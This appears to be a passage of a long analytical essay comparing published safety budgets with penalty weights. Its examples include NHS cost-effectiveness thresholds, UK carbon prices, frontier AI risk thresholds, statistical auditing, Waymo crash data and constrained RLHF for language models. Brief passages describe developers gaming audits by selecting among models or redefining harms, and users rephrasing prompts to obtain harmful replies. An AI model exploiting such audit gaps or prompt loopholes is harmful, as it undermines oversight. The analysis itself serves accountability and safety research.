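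The two official values also make the health budget look odd, which gives critics of budgets a strong example. If £15,000 buys a QALY and society values one at £70,000, another £15,000 for the NHS would produce health worth more than four times its cost. Either the government thinks other uses of the money, including lower taxes, are worth as much, or the budget is too small by the government's own valuation.

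### The dispute over the measured price

This shadow price is an estimate, and people whose interests it threatens have challenged it. The OHE, a health economics institute that the drug industry founded, said in 2015 that a shortage of data had forced Claxton and colleagues to rely on many strong assumptions. *Is investing in medicines harming the health of the UK population?*, from the ABPI, the industry's trade body, goes further and says that nobody knows what the NHS gives up. Claxton and colleagues acknowledge substantial uncertainty, but the true figure would have to be about twice their estimate to justify the new range.

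The dispute intensified after researchers converted the price into deaths. Cross, Claxton and Hill, in *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals* (2026), calculated that the deal would cost the NHS in England £44.7 billion by 2036 if the budget did not rise to cover it, and that this would lead to about 229,000 deaths. They also cite an estimate that the medicines NICE approved between 2000 and 2020 gave patients 3.75 million years of healthy life but deprived others of 5 million.

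A reply, *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?*, objects that the deaths are modelled and will never be observed, and that the calculation ignores the health gains from the extra medicines. The second objection is right, so 229,000 is a gross figure. The reply also applies the method to resident doctors' recent pay rises, to argue that it leads to unacceptable conclusions, and gets 100,000 to 120,000 deaths before adding an allowance for social care.

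That comparison overstates the number of deaths from the pay rises. The reply assumes £153,000 per death, but £44.7 billion divided by 229,000 is about £195,000, which would put the deaths at about 77,000 to 92,000. More importantly, a large number of deaths doesn't refute the method. If the NHS budget is fixed, higher pay does displace care, and the reply itself proposes assessing all large spending in the same way.

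The political difficulty is that nobody can name the patients who lose when the threshold rises. In November 2026 the trade body estimated that 15,000 patients a year could benefit from the higher threshold (Marshall, 2026, *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*). Each of them has a diagnosis and a doctor, while the patients who lose are spread across every other service. Claxton and colleagues hoped that their estimate would make those patients "less abstract". It has done so in the department's calculations, but ministers still raised the threshold.

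### A carbon price taken from a target

Britain deliberately switched from stating a price to stating a limit. In the 2000s, officials appraising a road or power station were meant to value each tonne of carbon dioxide at the damage it would do worldwide over its lifetime. Guidance from 2002 suggested £70 per tonne of carbon (about £19 per tonne of carbon dioxide), with a range from half to double that. In 2007 the government raised the figure to about £25 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

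The Department of Energy and Climate Change gave up this approach in *Carbon Valuation in UK Policy Appraisal* (2009) for two main reasons. First, estimates of the damage varied enormously because they depend on how much weight to give people born centuries from now, losses in poor countries and unlikely catastrophes. Second, the new Climate Change Act 2008 required an 80% cut in emissions by 2050, and a price based on damage might be too low to meet that target. If so, departments would reject measures that the law made necessary.

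The department therefore set the price at the estimated cost per tonne of the most expensive measure needed to meet the target. This is the shadow price of a binding budget, which the department calculated deliberately and gave to everyone who spends public money. For emissions outside the European trading system, the price was £60 per tonne in 2020, rising to £200 in 2050, plus or minus 50%.

The limit was certainly easier to agree on than the damage per tonne, which economists had been arguing about for years. The House of Commons passed the Act by 463 votes to 3. Publishing the shadow price also dealt with the problem that Tengs and colleagues had found, at least for carbon, because transport and housing officials now used the same price per tonne.

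But a price derived from a target can't be used to judge whether the target is right. In 2019 Parliament tightened the target to net zero, and when the government recalculated its values in 2021, the central figure for 2020 rose from about £70 per tonne to about £240. It rose because the new target would be harder to meet, not because a tonne did more than three times as much damage, so an official who took it for an estimate of harm would be badly misled. The new figure was also imprecise, with a range of roughly £120 to £360, because it depends on what technology will cost decades from now. Deriving the price from the target therefore still required an uncertain forecast, though a somewhat more tractable one than the forecast of damage it replaced.

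Agreement on a limit may last only until people notice its cost. Parliament accepted net zero without a formal vote, two years before the new carbon values appeared. In October 2025 the Conservative Party, whose own government had legislated for net zero, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act, largely on grounds of cost.

### Thresholds for frontier AI

Developers of the most capable AI models face the same choice when they decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish two kinds of limit. A risk threshold caps the likelihood of a given harm. In their template, the chance that cybercriminals use a system to cause a certain amount of damage must not rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. Under a capability threshold, the company must add safeguards once a model can do a specified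 thing, such as give useful instructions for making a biological weapon.

Risk thresholds are common in other fields, and they are stated in natural units. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should occur less than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators call a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, the operator has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of doing so is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit, so the required level of safety depends on comparing costs with benefits.

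These limits are less of a guide than they seem. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the highest yearly probability that regulators call acceptable is 100,000 times the lowest. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators had apparently copied their limits from other industries or countries. Shipping regulators are an exception, because they based theirs on a ratio of economic benefit to deaths. They calculated this ratio for aviation, using airline revenue as the measure of benefit, and applied it to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this method would suit AI, since much of the benefit of a scientific advance never shows up in a company's revenue.

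They argue that risk thresholds keep a company from deciding later to accept whatever risk it finds, because the acceptable level is fixed in advance. That seems right, although, as they say, it also gives the company a reason to produce low estimates. They also argue that setting equal thresholds for different dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, leads to a consistent use of safety resources. This is true only if safety costs about the same in both areas. If preventing a death from a cyberattack costs ten times as much as preventing one from a biological weapon, equal thresholds reproduce the spread that Tengs and colleagues found.

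In 2024, Koessler and colleagues advised companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds, because nobody could estimate the risks reliably enough, and to use risk thresholds to help set them. They gave no figure for an acceptable risk, but they listed the questions a company would have to answer to choose one, including how to weigh harms against benefits and how much the cost of safeguards should count. They pointed out that companies already answer these questions implicitly whenever they release a model.

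Later criteria mostly followed the practical half of this advice. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers should define measurable tiers of capability for each serious risk and state which tiers they would find unacceptable. They may add estimates of risk, but don't have to. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* comes closer to a unit of harm, because it defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. But its thresholds are also based on capabilities, it doesn't specify what probability of severe harm would be acceptable, and, like the EU code, it doesn't state a price for harm.

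Nobody can work out the price implied by a safety limit without knowing how much the limit reduces the probability of harm. Suppose a company delays a model by a month to add safeguards, at a cost of $500 million, and the safeguards cut the chance of an attack killing 1,000 people by a tenth of a percentage point. The company has paid $500 million to prevent one expected death, roughly 40 times the value that US agencies place on a statistical life. That might be excessive, or it might be sensible if the safeguards also protect against something far worse. If the company says only that its model had crossed a capability threshold, an outsider can see the delay and its cost but can't work out how many deaths it was expected to prevent.

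The same framework lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as long as OpenAI says so publicly and judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Koessler and colleagues had warned that this kind of reasoning makes all companies more reckless, because each measures the risk it adds against what its competitors are expected to do. A limit that changes with the competition depends on what the company would lose by keeping it, whatever units the limit is stated in.

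## What an outside auditor can check

People outside a company can check whether it has kept to a safety limit, even if nobody knows what exchange rate between reward and harm the limit implies. When OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019, it suggested that governments could one day use measures like the ones in Safety Gym to create safety standards. Advocates of budgets can therefore argue for them without claiming that people choose the numbers well.

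### A claim that can turn out to be false

Ramirez and colleagues make this argument about accountability. In steps, it is:

1. A budget is a claim about the finished model, and the claim is either true or false.
2. Anyone who can test the model can check the claim, report the result and dispute it.
3. A developer who wants to relax the budget has to change the stated number, which other people can see.
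4. A penalty weight states no level of harm. Outsiders can still measure the harm, but they have no stated level to compare it with.
5. Lowering a weight looks like routine tuning, so a developer can relax the requirement without telling anyone.

One example is a classifier that is supposed to have no fairness gap. The developer accepts a small gap to improve accuracy, then reports only the accuracy.

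This argument doesn't depend on the developer choosing the level well. If the delivery company picked "3 collisions a month" at random, an auditor could still check whether the vehicle stayed within that limit. The odd answers people gave in surveys about acceptable risk therefore don't damage the argument. But confirming that the vehicle stays within the limit doesn't tell the auditor whether 3 was a good choice.

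The argument supports publishing a level, which is different from training with one. The company could train its vehicle with a weight of 100 deliveries per collision, observe about 3 collisions a month and promise no more than 4. An auditor could test that promise without knowing how the company trained the vehicle. Ramirez and colleagues would reply that constrained training aims at the promised level from the start. That makes the promise easier to keep without changing how easily an auditor can check it.

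Outsiders can tell whether a change to a safety budget makes it stricter or looser, as long as the definition of a collision stays the same. A limit of 5 collisions a month is looser than a limit of 3. A change to the penalty in an exchange rate is harder to interpret without knowing the reward. Raising the penalty from 100 points per collision to 500 looks stricter, but it is looser if the company has also raised the reward from 1 point per delivery to 10, because 50 deliveries now offset a collision instead of 100. A company can still quietly relax a budget by changing what counts as a collision.

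### How many trials a limit needs

Suppose an auditor wants to check a limit of one harmful outcome in 10,000 trials. If the true rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The auditor can rule out any rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The borderline case is

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

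because $\ln 0.05$ is close to −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. After $n$ clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about $3/n$, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 clean trials. If one harmful outcome occurs, the auditor needs about 47,000 trials to reach the same conclusion, and if three occur, about 78,000.

A language model can produce 30,000 replies quickly, but a person or program then has to judge them. If the judge catches only half of the harmful replies, finding none in 30,000 shows only that fewer than 2 in 10,000 are harmful. The prompts also have to differ enough from each other, because 30,000 versions of one question are not independent trials.

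An agent that uses its whole budget is even harder to audit. If the delivery vehicle averages exactly 3 collisions a month, it will pass a 95% test against a limit of 3 only about 5% of the time, however long the test lasts. A vehicle that averages 2 must drive for a year or more to have an 80% chance of passing, and one that averages 2.9 must drive for about 150 years. A company that expects an audit therefore has to train its vehicle to a stricter limit than the one it publishes.

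The auditor could reverse the burden of proof and object only if good evidence shows that the vehicle exceeds the limit. The vehicle that averages 3 collisions a month would then nearly always pass, but so would some vehicles that break the limit. In a one-month test, the auditor would object only after at least 7 collisions, and a vehicle that averages 4 has that many in only 11% of months. A published budget is incomplete until someone decides whether the evidence must show that a vehicle meets the limit or that it exceeds it.

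### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the RAND research institute, applied this arithmetic to self-driving cars. They took the rates for American drivers in 2013 as the limits to check:

| Miles of driving needed to | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than this, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
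| Estimate a rate of this size to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that a car 20% safer than this is safer | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

All these figures use 95% confidence, and the last row also requires an 80% chance that the test detects the improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, the distance would rise to 215 billion miles.

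Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show self-driving cars were safe through test driving alone before selling them. They recommended adding simulation, mathematical modelling and pilot studies, along with regulations that change as evidence comes in. An auditor who relies on a simulation has to check that it resembles real roads, particularly in the rare situations that kill people.

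Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. That is almost the distance in the first row, but that row applies only if nobody dies. At the human rate, we would expect about three deaths over that distance, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. The company also drove these miles with the public already on the roads, so the evidence wasn't available when it was needed to decide whether to allow the cars there.

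Frequent harms are easier to check than rare ones. According to Quartz (2026), Waymo's cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers on the same routes, over more than 220 million miles. Serious injuries are much more common than deaths, so counting both together gives a usable comparison much sooner. The result is good evidence about serious and fatal crashes combined, but an auditor can't treat it as a 94% reduction in deaths.

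### Limits with a tolerated chance of failure

An auditor normally tests a model after training. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), build a test into the training algorithm. They call such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The requirement is

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

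Here $D$ is the data, $a(D)$ is the solution the algorithm produces from it, and $g$ measures how far that solution exceeds the limit on harm. The user chooses $g$ and $\delta$. The probability applies to the training procedure. With $\delta = 0.05$, at most 5% of possible data sets may lead the algorithm to return a solution that breaks the limit. How often the agent causes harm depends on the limit itself.

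The algorithm works as follows:

1. It divides the data into two parts.
2. Using the first part, it looks for a solution that does well at the task and seems likely to pass the test in the next step.
3. Using the second part, it calculates an upper bound on the solution's average harm.
4. If the bound is within the limit, it returns the solution. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

The algorithm needs separate data for the test because a solution chosen for looking safe on one set of data usually looks safer there than it really is. If the test has $m$ independent measurements of harm, with average $\bar c$ and standard deviation $s$, one common upper bound is

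$$U = \bar c + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}$$

where $t$ is a number from a standard statistical table, about 1.7 for $\delta = 0.05$ and the sample sizes below. Suppose delivery vehicles average 2.5 collisions a month in the test, with a standard deviation of 1.6. After 25 vehicle-months the bound is 3.05, so the algorithm refuses to certify a limit of 3. After 100 vehicle-months the bound is 2.77, and the same driving passes. "No Solution Found" can therefore mean that the vehicle is dangerous or only that there is too little data.

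Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. Their algorithm had to improve the existing rule for calculating insulin doses before meals without making low blood sugar more common. In 200 trials, it never broke this limit, and it found better rules with one to five months of data. A standard algorithm whose reward penalised low blood sugar often proposed rules that made it more common.

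The experiment supports testing before changing a treatment more than it supports limits over penalties. The standard algorithm used a penalty, but it also had no safety test, so it returned whichever rule looked best, however weak the evidence. A safety test could equally reject bad rules from a penalty-based algorithm. Requiring a new rule to be "no worse than now" also avoids the difficulty of choosing a level, because nobody has to say how much low blood sugar is acceptable.

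### The same guarantee for a language model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* adapts the method to language models, using a learned cost model to score the harm in each reply. During training, the limit applies to the average score plus a safety margin, which makes the language model more likely to pass the test afterwards. The margin grows when scores vary more or the test has fewer prompts.

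In one experiment, the researchers allowed a 10% chance of returning an unsafe model and repeated the whole procedure 30 times. Every model passed the test, and none was unsafe on a larger set of prompts. By the formula above, 30 clean trials put the failure rate below about 9.5%, just enough to support the promised 10%. But the researchers created the 30 training sets by resampling the same data, so the trials weren't fully independent and the support is somewhat weaker.

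A bigger problem is what the limit means. The high-confidence version leaves out the terms that fixed the zero point in Dai and colleagues' cost model. Adding 10 to every score would therefore fit its training data equally well, but a model that had met a limit of 0 might then fail it. The statistical guarantee can be perfectly sound and still tell an auditor little about how many replies are harmful. (The printed algorithm also forgets to subtract the limit in its safety test, so an auditor who followed it literally would check every model against 0, including one with a stated limit of −12.)

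An auditor also has to ask how many models failed before one passed. Suppose a developer trains 20 models that are all exactly at the limit and gives each a fresh test with a 5% chance of wrongly passing it. The chance that at least one passes is 64%. If one does, the developer can publish only that model's result without reporting a false number.

### What a passed audit leaves out

The same researchers also trained models with limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, once for each limit. The high-confidence method met all five, and the original Safe RLHF method met the first three. An auditor who checked only the limit of 0 would have passed every model without learning that much lower harm scores were possible. Whether the developer should have aimed for them depends on how much helpfulness the model would have lost.

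A developer can choose a safety budget that its system already meets. Suppose a delivery vehicle has 8 collisions a month with no safety constraint, and the company measures this before announcing a budget of 10. An auditor will correctly report that the company complies with its limit, even though the limit didn't change how the vehicle drives.

Even a budget that restrains the agent can leave cheap safety improvements unused. Suppose engineers develop a careful mode, in which the vehicle takes corners more slowly:

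| Mode | Deliveries | Collisions | Score at 100 deliveries per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 1,400 | 3 | 1,100 |
| Careful | 1,390 | 1.5 | 1,240 |
| Fast | 1,600 | 8 | 800 |

Under a budget of 3 collisions, a vehicle that must use one mode all month chooses medium driving, because it makes 10 more deliveries than careful driving. A vehicle that can mix modes drives carefully for about 77% of the month and fast for the rest, making 1,438 deliveries and averaging 3 collisions. A vehicle with a penalty weight of 100 instead of a budget drives carefully all month and has half as many collisions. An auditor who checks only whether vehicles stay within the budget will pass all three.

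The count may also miss harm or include trivial incidents. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the American road-safety institute IIHS, describes an analysis of 736 crashes on public roads involving vehicles with their automation engaged. The researchers judged only 22% of them serious enough to report to the police. A company could therefore look about 4.5 times as dangerous if every crash were counted instead of only those serious enough to report. The benchmark for human drivers also depends on which crashes are counted. Kalra and Paddock give 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, but 382 when an estimate of unreported crashes is included.

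The researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company's mileage was available. If another company had published a limit on crashes per mile, no outsider could have checked whether the company met it. An auditor needs to see both numbers in a rate, and a regulator might forget to ask for the mileage because it seems harmless.

An audit of one harm also can't detect another that nobody has thought to measure. Thomas and colleagues say that their framework doesn't address undesirable behaviour the user never considered. Penalty weights share this weakness with budgets, since they can't apply to an unmeasured harm either. But a certificate of compliance may make people less likely to look for unmeasured harms.

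Finally, conditions may change after the test. The guarantee for language models assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the test data, but people who want harmful replies will rephrase their requests until something works. Chittepu and colleagues give a similar warning about their method of choosing a weight from sample prompts. Quartz points out that Waymo's record comes from urban roads the company had already mapped, so it is weak evidence of how the cars would do on a mountain road in snow. The record may also not apply after a software update, because an earlier version of the software drove those miles.

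Ramirez and colleagues accept that a model can meet a requirement in development and break it in use, and reply that penalties have the same problem. They are right, but they don't mention one advantage of a budget in natural units, such as collisions. People can keep counting collisions after the vehicle is on the road and compare the total with the promised limit, without access to the vehicle's code.

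### What a published weight reveals

An auditor who has a penalty weight can convert it into an indifference point, as Knox and colleagues did for published driving rewards, and compare it with the developer's other decisions. Suppose each delivery earns the company $4 and the penalty weight is 100 deliveries per collision. Avoiding a collision is then worth $400. If the company recently refused to pay $50 a month for parking sensors that would prevent one collision every two months, it declined to prevent collisions at $100 each. The auditor can ask why the company valued avoiding a collision so differently in the two decisions.

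An auditor can check a stated exchange rate in a few minutes, however rare the harm is. If a driving reward is measured in dollars and deducts $1 million for a death, the auditor can see that this is far below the $11.6 million at which the US Department of Transportation values preventing one. Verifying a limit on deaths, by contrast, takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving. Aviation regulators use a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, and verifying it would take 3 billion flight-hours without such a failure.

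A stated weight can also be true or false, a point that is missing from the accountability argument. If a developer says it trained the agent with a weight of 100 deliveries per collision, the code and training records can show whether it did. But an auditor needs the company's permission to see those records and the whole reward function, and can't convert the weight to dollars if the terms of the reward have no common unit.

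An auditor who confirms a weight knows what the developer trained for, but not what the agent learned. This matters most for rare harms, where weights are otherwise very convenient to audit. An agent that never experiences a fatal crash in training may learn nothing from the penalty for one, whether that penalty is $1 million or $11.6 million.

People who live along the delivery route also can't learn from the weight how many collisions to expect, which is the number that matters most to them. The same weight of 100 led to 3 collisions a month before the company improved its route planner and 8 a month afterwards, yet the company could truthfully tell residents that it valued their safety as much as before.

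The two kinds of statement therefore let an auditor answer different questions:

| Question | With a published budget | With a published weight |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent cause more harm than the developer promised? | Yes, with enough trials | No |
| Has the developer relaxed the requirement? | Yes, if the cost measure is unchanged | Yes, if the scales of reward and cost are unchanged |
| How much reward does the developer require for one more unit of harm? | Only with results for other policies | Yes |
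| Could the agent cause much less harm for slightly less reward? | Only with results for other policies | Only with results for other policies |
| Does the cost measure leave out an important harm? | No | No |

The developer usually has the results for other policies, since it has probably trained several versions of the agent before choosing one. Without those results, an auditor who finds 3 collisions a month cannot know that careful driving would have halved that number but meant 10 fewer deliveries.

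## Procedures that set a budget and report its price

The person who sets a budget needs results for other policies as much as an auditor does. Several procedures provide these results, and most show how much a limit reduces reward. The oldest come from water engineering, where planners weighed money against floods, fish and pollution long before anyone trained an agent under a budget.

### Asking whether each trade is worth making

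Haimes and Hall introduced the surrogate worth trade-off method in 1974. The interactive version, which Miettinen, Hakanen and Podkopaev describe in *Interactive Nonlinear Multiobjective Optimization Methods* (2016), has four steps:

1. The analyst picks one quantity to optimise, such as deliveries, and sets a starting limit on each of the others.
2. A program solves the constrained problem and returns the multiplier for each limit.
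3. The analyst turns each multiplier into an offer, such as 200 more deliveries for one more collision, and asks how desirable it is. The person answers with a whole number from −10 to 10, where 0 means indifference.
4. The analyst moves the limits in the direction of the answers, by several different amounts, and the person picks the best of the results. They then return to step 3, and stop when every answer is 0 or the person is satisfied.

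Suppose a manager at the delivery company feels that a collision is about as bad as losing 100 deliveries, but couldn't have named that figure. The answers might be:

| Budget | Offer | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 more deliveries for one more collision | 6 |
| 4 | 40 more deliveries for one more collision | −5 |
| 3 | 40 more deliveries for one more collision | −5 |
| 3 | 200 fewer deliveries for one fewer collision | −6 |

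At a budget of 3, the manager turns down offers to loosen or tighten it, so the search ends. The manager never answers 0, because the trade-off curve has a corner at 3. The method assumes smooth curves, so for this vehicle the analyst has to ask about loosening and tightening separately.

The manager still judges an exchange rate, but only by accepting or refusing particular trades. Miettinen and colleagues also describe a related method in which the person states the rate in every round. They find its theory convincing but its practical side less promising, because people must give consistent and correct rates. Rating offers has a milder version of the same problem, since people may answer inconsistently from one round to the next, and each extra kind of harm adds a question to every round. A person who refuses every trade can still answer the questions, but their answers will push the budget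 to zero.

Each new limit also requires solving the constrained problem again. The manager's three budgets would take three training runs, and a session that tries several step sizes in each round could take dozens. Repeated solving mattered less in the 1970s, when the problem was usually a set of equations.

Lindsay, Perlack and Willis, in *Decisions with Competing Objectives*, tried an earlier version of the method on Boston's sewage sludge. The city had to dispose of 96,000 dry tons a year by dumping it at sea, spreading it on land or burning it. They calculated 36 plans, each with a yearly cost, an index of expected environmental harm and an index of how uncertain that harm was. Here are three of the plans that use no ocean dumping:

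| Spread on land / burned (tons) | Yearly cost | Harm index | Uncertainty index | Saving per extra unit of harm | Saving per extra unit of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21,000 / 75,000 | $3.93 million | 42.7 | 12.6 | $615 | $109,988 |
| 48,000 / 48,000 | $3.79 million | 46.9 | 14.1 | $10,350 | $57,271 |
| 77,000 / 19,000 | $3.67 million | 51.5 | 15.7 | $20,859 | $450 |

The price of each limit depends on the other limit as well, so nobody can settle one of them in isolation.

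Three hypothetical decision makers rated the trades without seeing which disposal methods each plan used. Lindsay and colleagues fitted formulas to the ratings and solved for the plan at which each person would be indifferent to both trades. At those plans, the price of a unit of uncertainty ranged from $27,908 to $51,403, but the plans' costs differed by only 1.4%. People can apparently disagree widely about an exchange rate and still want nearly the same plan. It is less clear what they were judging, because a unit on an index of environmental harm is hard to interpret for anyone who didn't build the index.

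A few years later, the planning board for the Maumee River basin in the American Midwest used the method. *Level-B Multiobjective Planning for Water and Land* (Haimes, Das and Sung, 1979) describes the work. The objectives included the cost of controlling pollution, soil erosion, phosphorus, wildlife habitat, recreation and flood control, and the recommended plan came with its trade-off values. The case is good evidence that officials can work with trade-off values, but without a comparison it can't show that the board chose better because of them. Examining trade-offs is now standard in this field. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers (2024) teaches its planners that studies should let decision makers compare alternatives and see the important trade-offs between them.

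### Choosing from a computed curve

An analyst can also compute the whole trade-off curve first and let people choose a point on it. Shamir (1983), in *Experiences in multiobjective planning and management of water resources systems*, describes a plan for supplying water to 3 million people in the Dutch province of South Holland. One of the plan's curves plotted cost against damage to nature for 13 solutions. The cheapest solution cost 0.97 guilders per cubic metre and damaged a further 510 hectares, weighted by their value. The most expensive solution cost 1.58 guilders per cubic metre and reduced the damaged area by 584 hectares.

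The curve had a fairly sharp corner, where a plan avoided much of the damage for little more than the lowest cost. Going further would have cost a lot and avoided only a little more damage. A corner like this helps people who can't agree on an exchange rate, because a wide range of rates leads to the same plan. Shamir thought it impractical to get the answers an analyst would need to write a decision maker's preferences as a formula.

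For a trained agent, each point on the curve normally takes a training run. In *Threshold UCT* (2024), Kurečka, Nevyhoštěný and colleagues estimate the curve by planning instead. Their program needs a simulator of the task, a budget and a number of steps. At each step it does the following:

1. It simulates many possible sequences of actions from the current state and arranges them in a tree.
2. Working back from the ends of the branches, it estimates a trade-off curve between future reward and future cost at each point in the tree.
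3. It finds the corners of the current curve just below and just above the remaining budget, and randomises between the two actions that lead to them.
4. It carries out the chosen action and updates the remaining budget.

If the two corners have costs $c_l$ and $c_h$, the program takes the riskier action with probability

$$\frac{d - c_l}{c_h - c_l}$$

For the delivery vehicle with a budget of 4, this is (4 − 3)/(8 − 3) = 1/5, the share of fast driving in the earlier mix.

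The update in step 4 has to count a gamble's expected cost, whatever the outcome. For example, a gamble with a 50% chance of costing 2 units uses 1 unit of an expected-cost budget. If the agent gets that unit back when it wins, it can spend the unit again, and its average cost will exceed the budget.

Kurečka and colleagues compared Threshold UCT with two other planners, giving all three the same time per decision. The first, which adjusts a single penalty weight while it searches, usually stayed within the budget but was far too cautious. In a simulation of Manhattan traffic where the agent chose which maintenance requests to accept, this planner accepted almost none and earned as little as a tenth of Threshold UCT's reward. The second ignores harm during its search. On large grid maps with budgets above zero, it stayed within the budget in at most half of the test settings, compared with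 80–100% for Threshold UCT.

In Manhattan, Threshold UCT kept its average cost within the limit in about 74% of settings. It passed in all of them under a looser statistical test that allowed an excess of 0.05, half the cost of one missed deadline.

Threshold UCT requires no training runs, but it needs a simulator that represents the harms accurately, including rare ones. The researchers chose the budgets themselves instead of having someone pick a point from a displayed curve. Displaying the curve would be a small addition, because the program already estimates it at the starting state, and the curve's slope at the budget is the price. The estimate would probably be less accurate far from the budget, where the program searches less.

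### Paying to loosen a limit

Resilient constrained learning lets the training algorithm change the budget. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) applies this method to limits on a forecasting model's errors, because a designer may set limits so strict that no model can meet them all. Ding and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning in 2023.

The designer supplies an initial budget $d$ and a charge $h(z)$ for loosening it by $z$. The algorithm then solves

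$$\max_{z \ge 0}\; R(d+z) - h(z)$$

where $R$ is the trade-off curve. It loosens the budget until the reward from a little more loosening equals the extra charge, which is where $R'(d+z) = h'(z)$ if the curve is smooth. The output is a policy, a final budget and a price, and one training run can produce all three.

The charge is where the designer has to state an exchange rate. Suppose the delivery company starts with a budget of 2 collisions and measures the charge in deliveries:

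| Charge for loosening by $z$ collisions | Final budget | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| $200z^2$ | 2.5 | 1,300 |
| $50z^2$ | 3 | 1,400 |
| $10z^2$ | 4 | 1,440 |

With a charge of $50z^2$, the marginal charge at a budget of 3 is 100 deliveries per collision. A further collision would bring only 40 deliveries, so the algorithm stops there. The company must therefore choose among 200, 50 and 10 before training, which is no easier than choosing a penalty weight.

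A squared charge, which the forecasting paper gives as an example, is also close to zero for the first small step, so the algorithm will loosen every budget that binds, at least slightly. That may be fine for a rough target but not for a legal limit. A charge of 250 deliveries for each extra collision would hold the budget at 2 collisions, but it is simply a penalty weight on collisions above the limit.

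The method also makes the budget depend on the scale of the reward. If a programmer raises the reward from 1 point per delivery to 10 and leaves the charge at $50z^2$ points, the final budget rises from 3 collisions to 6. Forecasting errors are a mild test of the method, because nobody had to defend the loosened limits to people who might be hurt as a result.

### Learning limits from demonstrations

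Inverse constrained reinforcement learning is meant for designers who can't write the constraint down at all. A safe distance for merging onto a motorway, for example, depends on speed, traffic and weather. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe the general procedure. Its inputs are a reward function and recordings of experts who respect the constraint:

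1. The algorithm trains an agent to maximise the reward.
2. It compares the agent's behaviour with the experts'. If the agent takes a short cut that the experts avoid, the short cut is probably forbidden, so the algorithm gives it a cost.
3. It trains the agent again with the new cost and repeats the comparison until the agent behaves like the experts.

The procedure outputs a learned cost function and a policy constrained by it. It requires repeated rounds of training, although some versions update the policy and the cost function together in one long run.

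Someone still has to supply the reward, even though nobody has to say what a harm is worth, and an error in the reward can make the inferred constraint wrong. Suppose the company's human drivers all drive at medium speed. An algorithm that assumes they want to make as many deliveries as possible will conclude that something forbids fast driving. But if the drivers are paid by the hour, they may just have no reason to hurry. Many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same behaviour, and according to the survey, researchers assume a known reward partly to avoid this ambiguity.

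*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) still takes a budget as an input, but sets it to zero, so anything with a cost is forbidden. This suits rules that experts never break, but it can't represent a tolerance of 3 collisions a month, because the experts' own collisions would count as permitted behaviour. With a budget above zero, the learned costs would have no natural unit, since doubling both the cost function and the budget permits the same policies.

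The algorithm can also learn an exchange rate without showing it to anyone. In *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues train the agent on

$$r(s,a) - \lambda \cdot \phi(s,a)$$

where $\phi$ describes features of the situation and $\lambda$ contains a learned weight for each. A weight rises when its feature is more common in the agent's behaviour than in the experts'. These are penalty weights, measured in reward, and a designer could inspect them before using the agent.

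The experts in that study were trained agents that had received the true constraints. This makes it simple to check what the algorithm learned, but it also makes the test easier than learning from real drivers, who make mistakes and disagree about what is safe.

### Pricing harm when a language model is used

The method from Chittepu and colleagues that selects among a language model's replies comes closest to printing budgets and prices side by side. Its inputs are a reward model, a cost model, a budget and a set of sample prompts. They used 2,000 prompts with 20 replies to each, and found the weight as follows:

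1. The reward and cost models score all 40,000 replies.
2. For a trial weight, the program estimates the average harm score if the language model favoured replies with a high reward minus weighted harm.
3. A higher weight never raises this average, so the program can keep halving the range of possible weights until it finds the one that meets the budget.
4. The program repeats the search on 10,000 resampled versions of the data, which takes about two minutes, and uses a weight near the top of the results as a precaution.

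Chittepu and colleagues call the result a "shadow price for harmfulness". For one model, they report it at a series of limits:

| Limit on average harm score | Price | Average harm score reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −3.75 | 0.27 | −3.89 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | No solution | |

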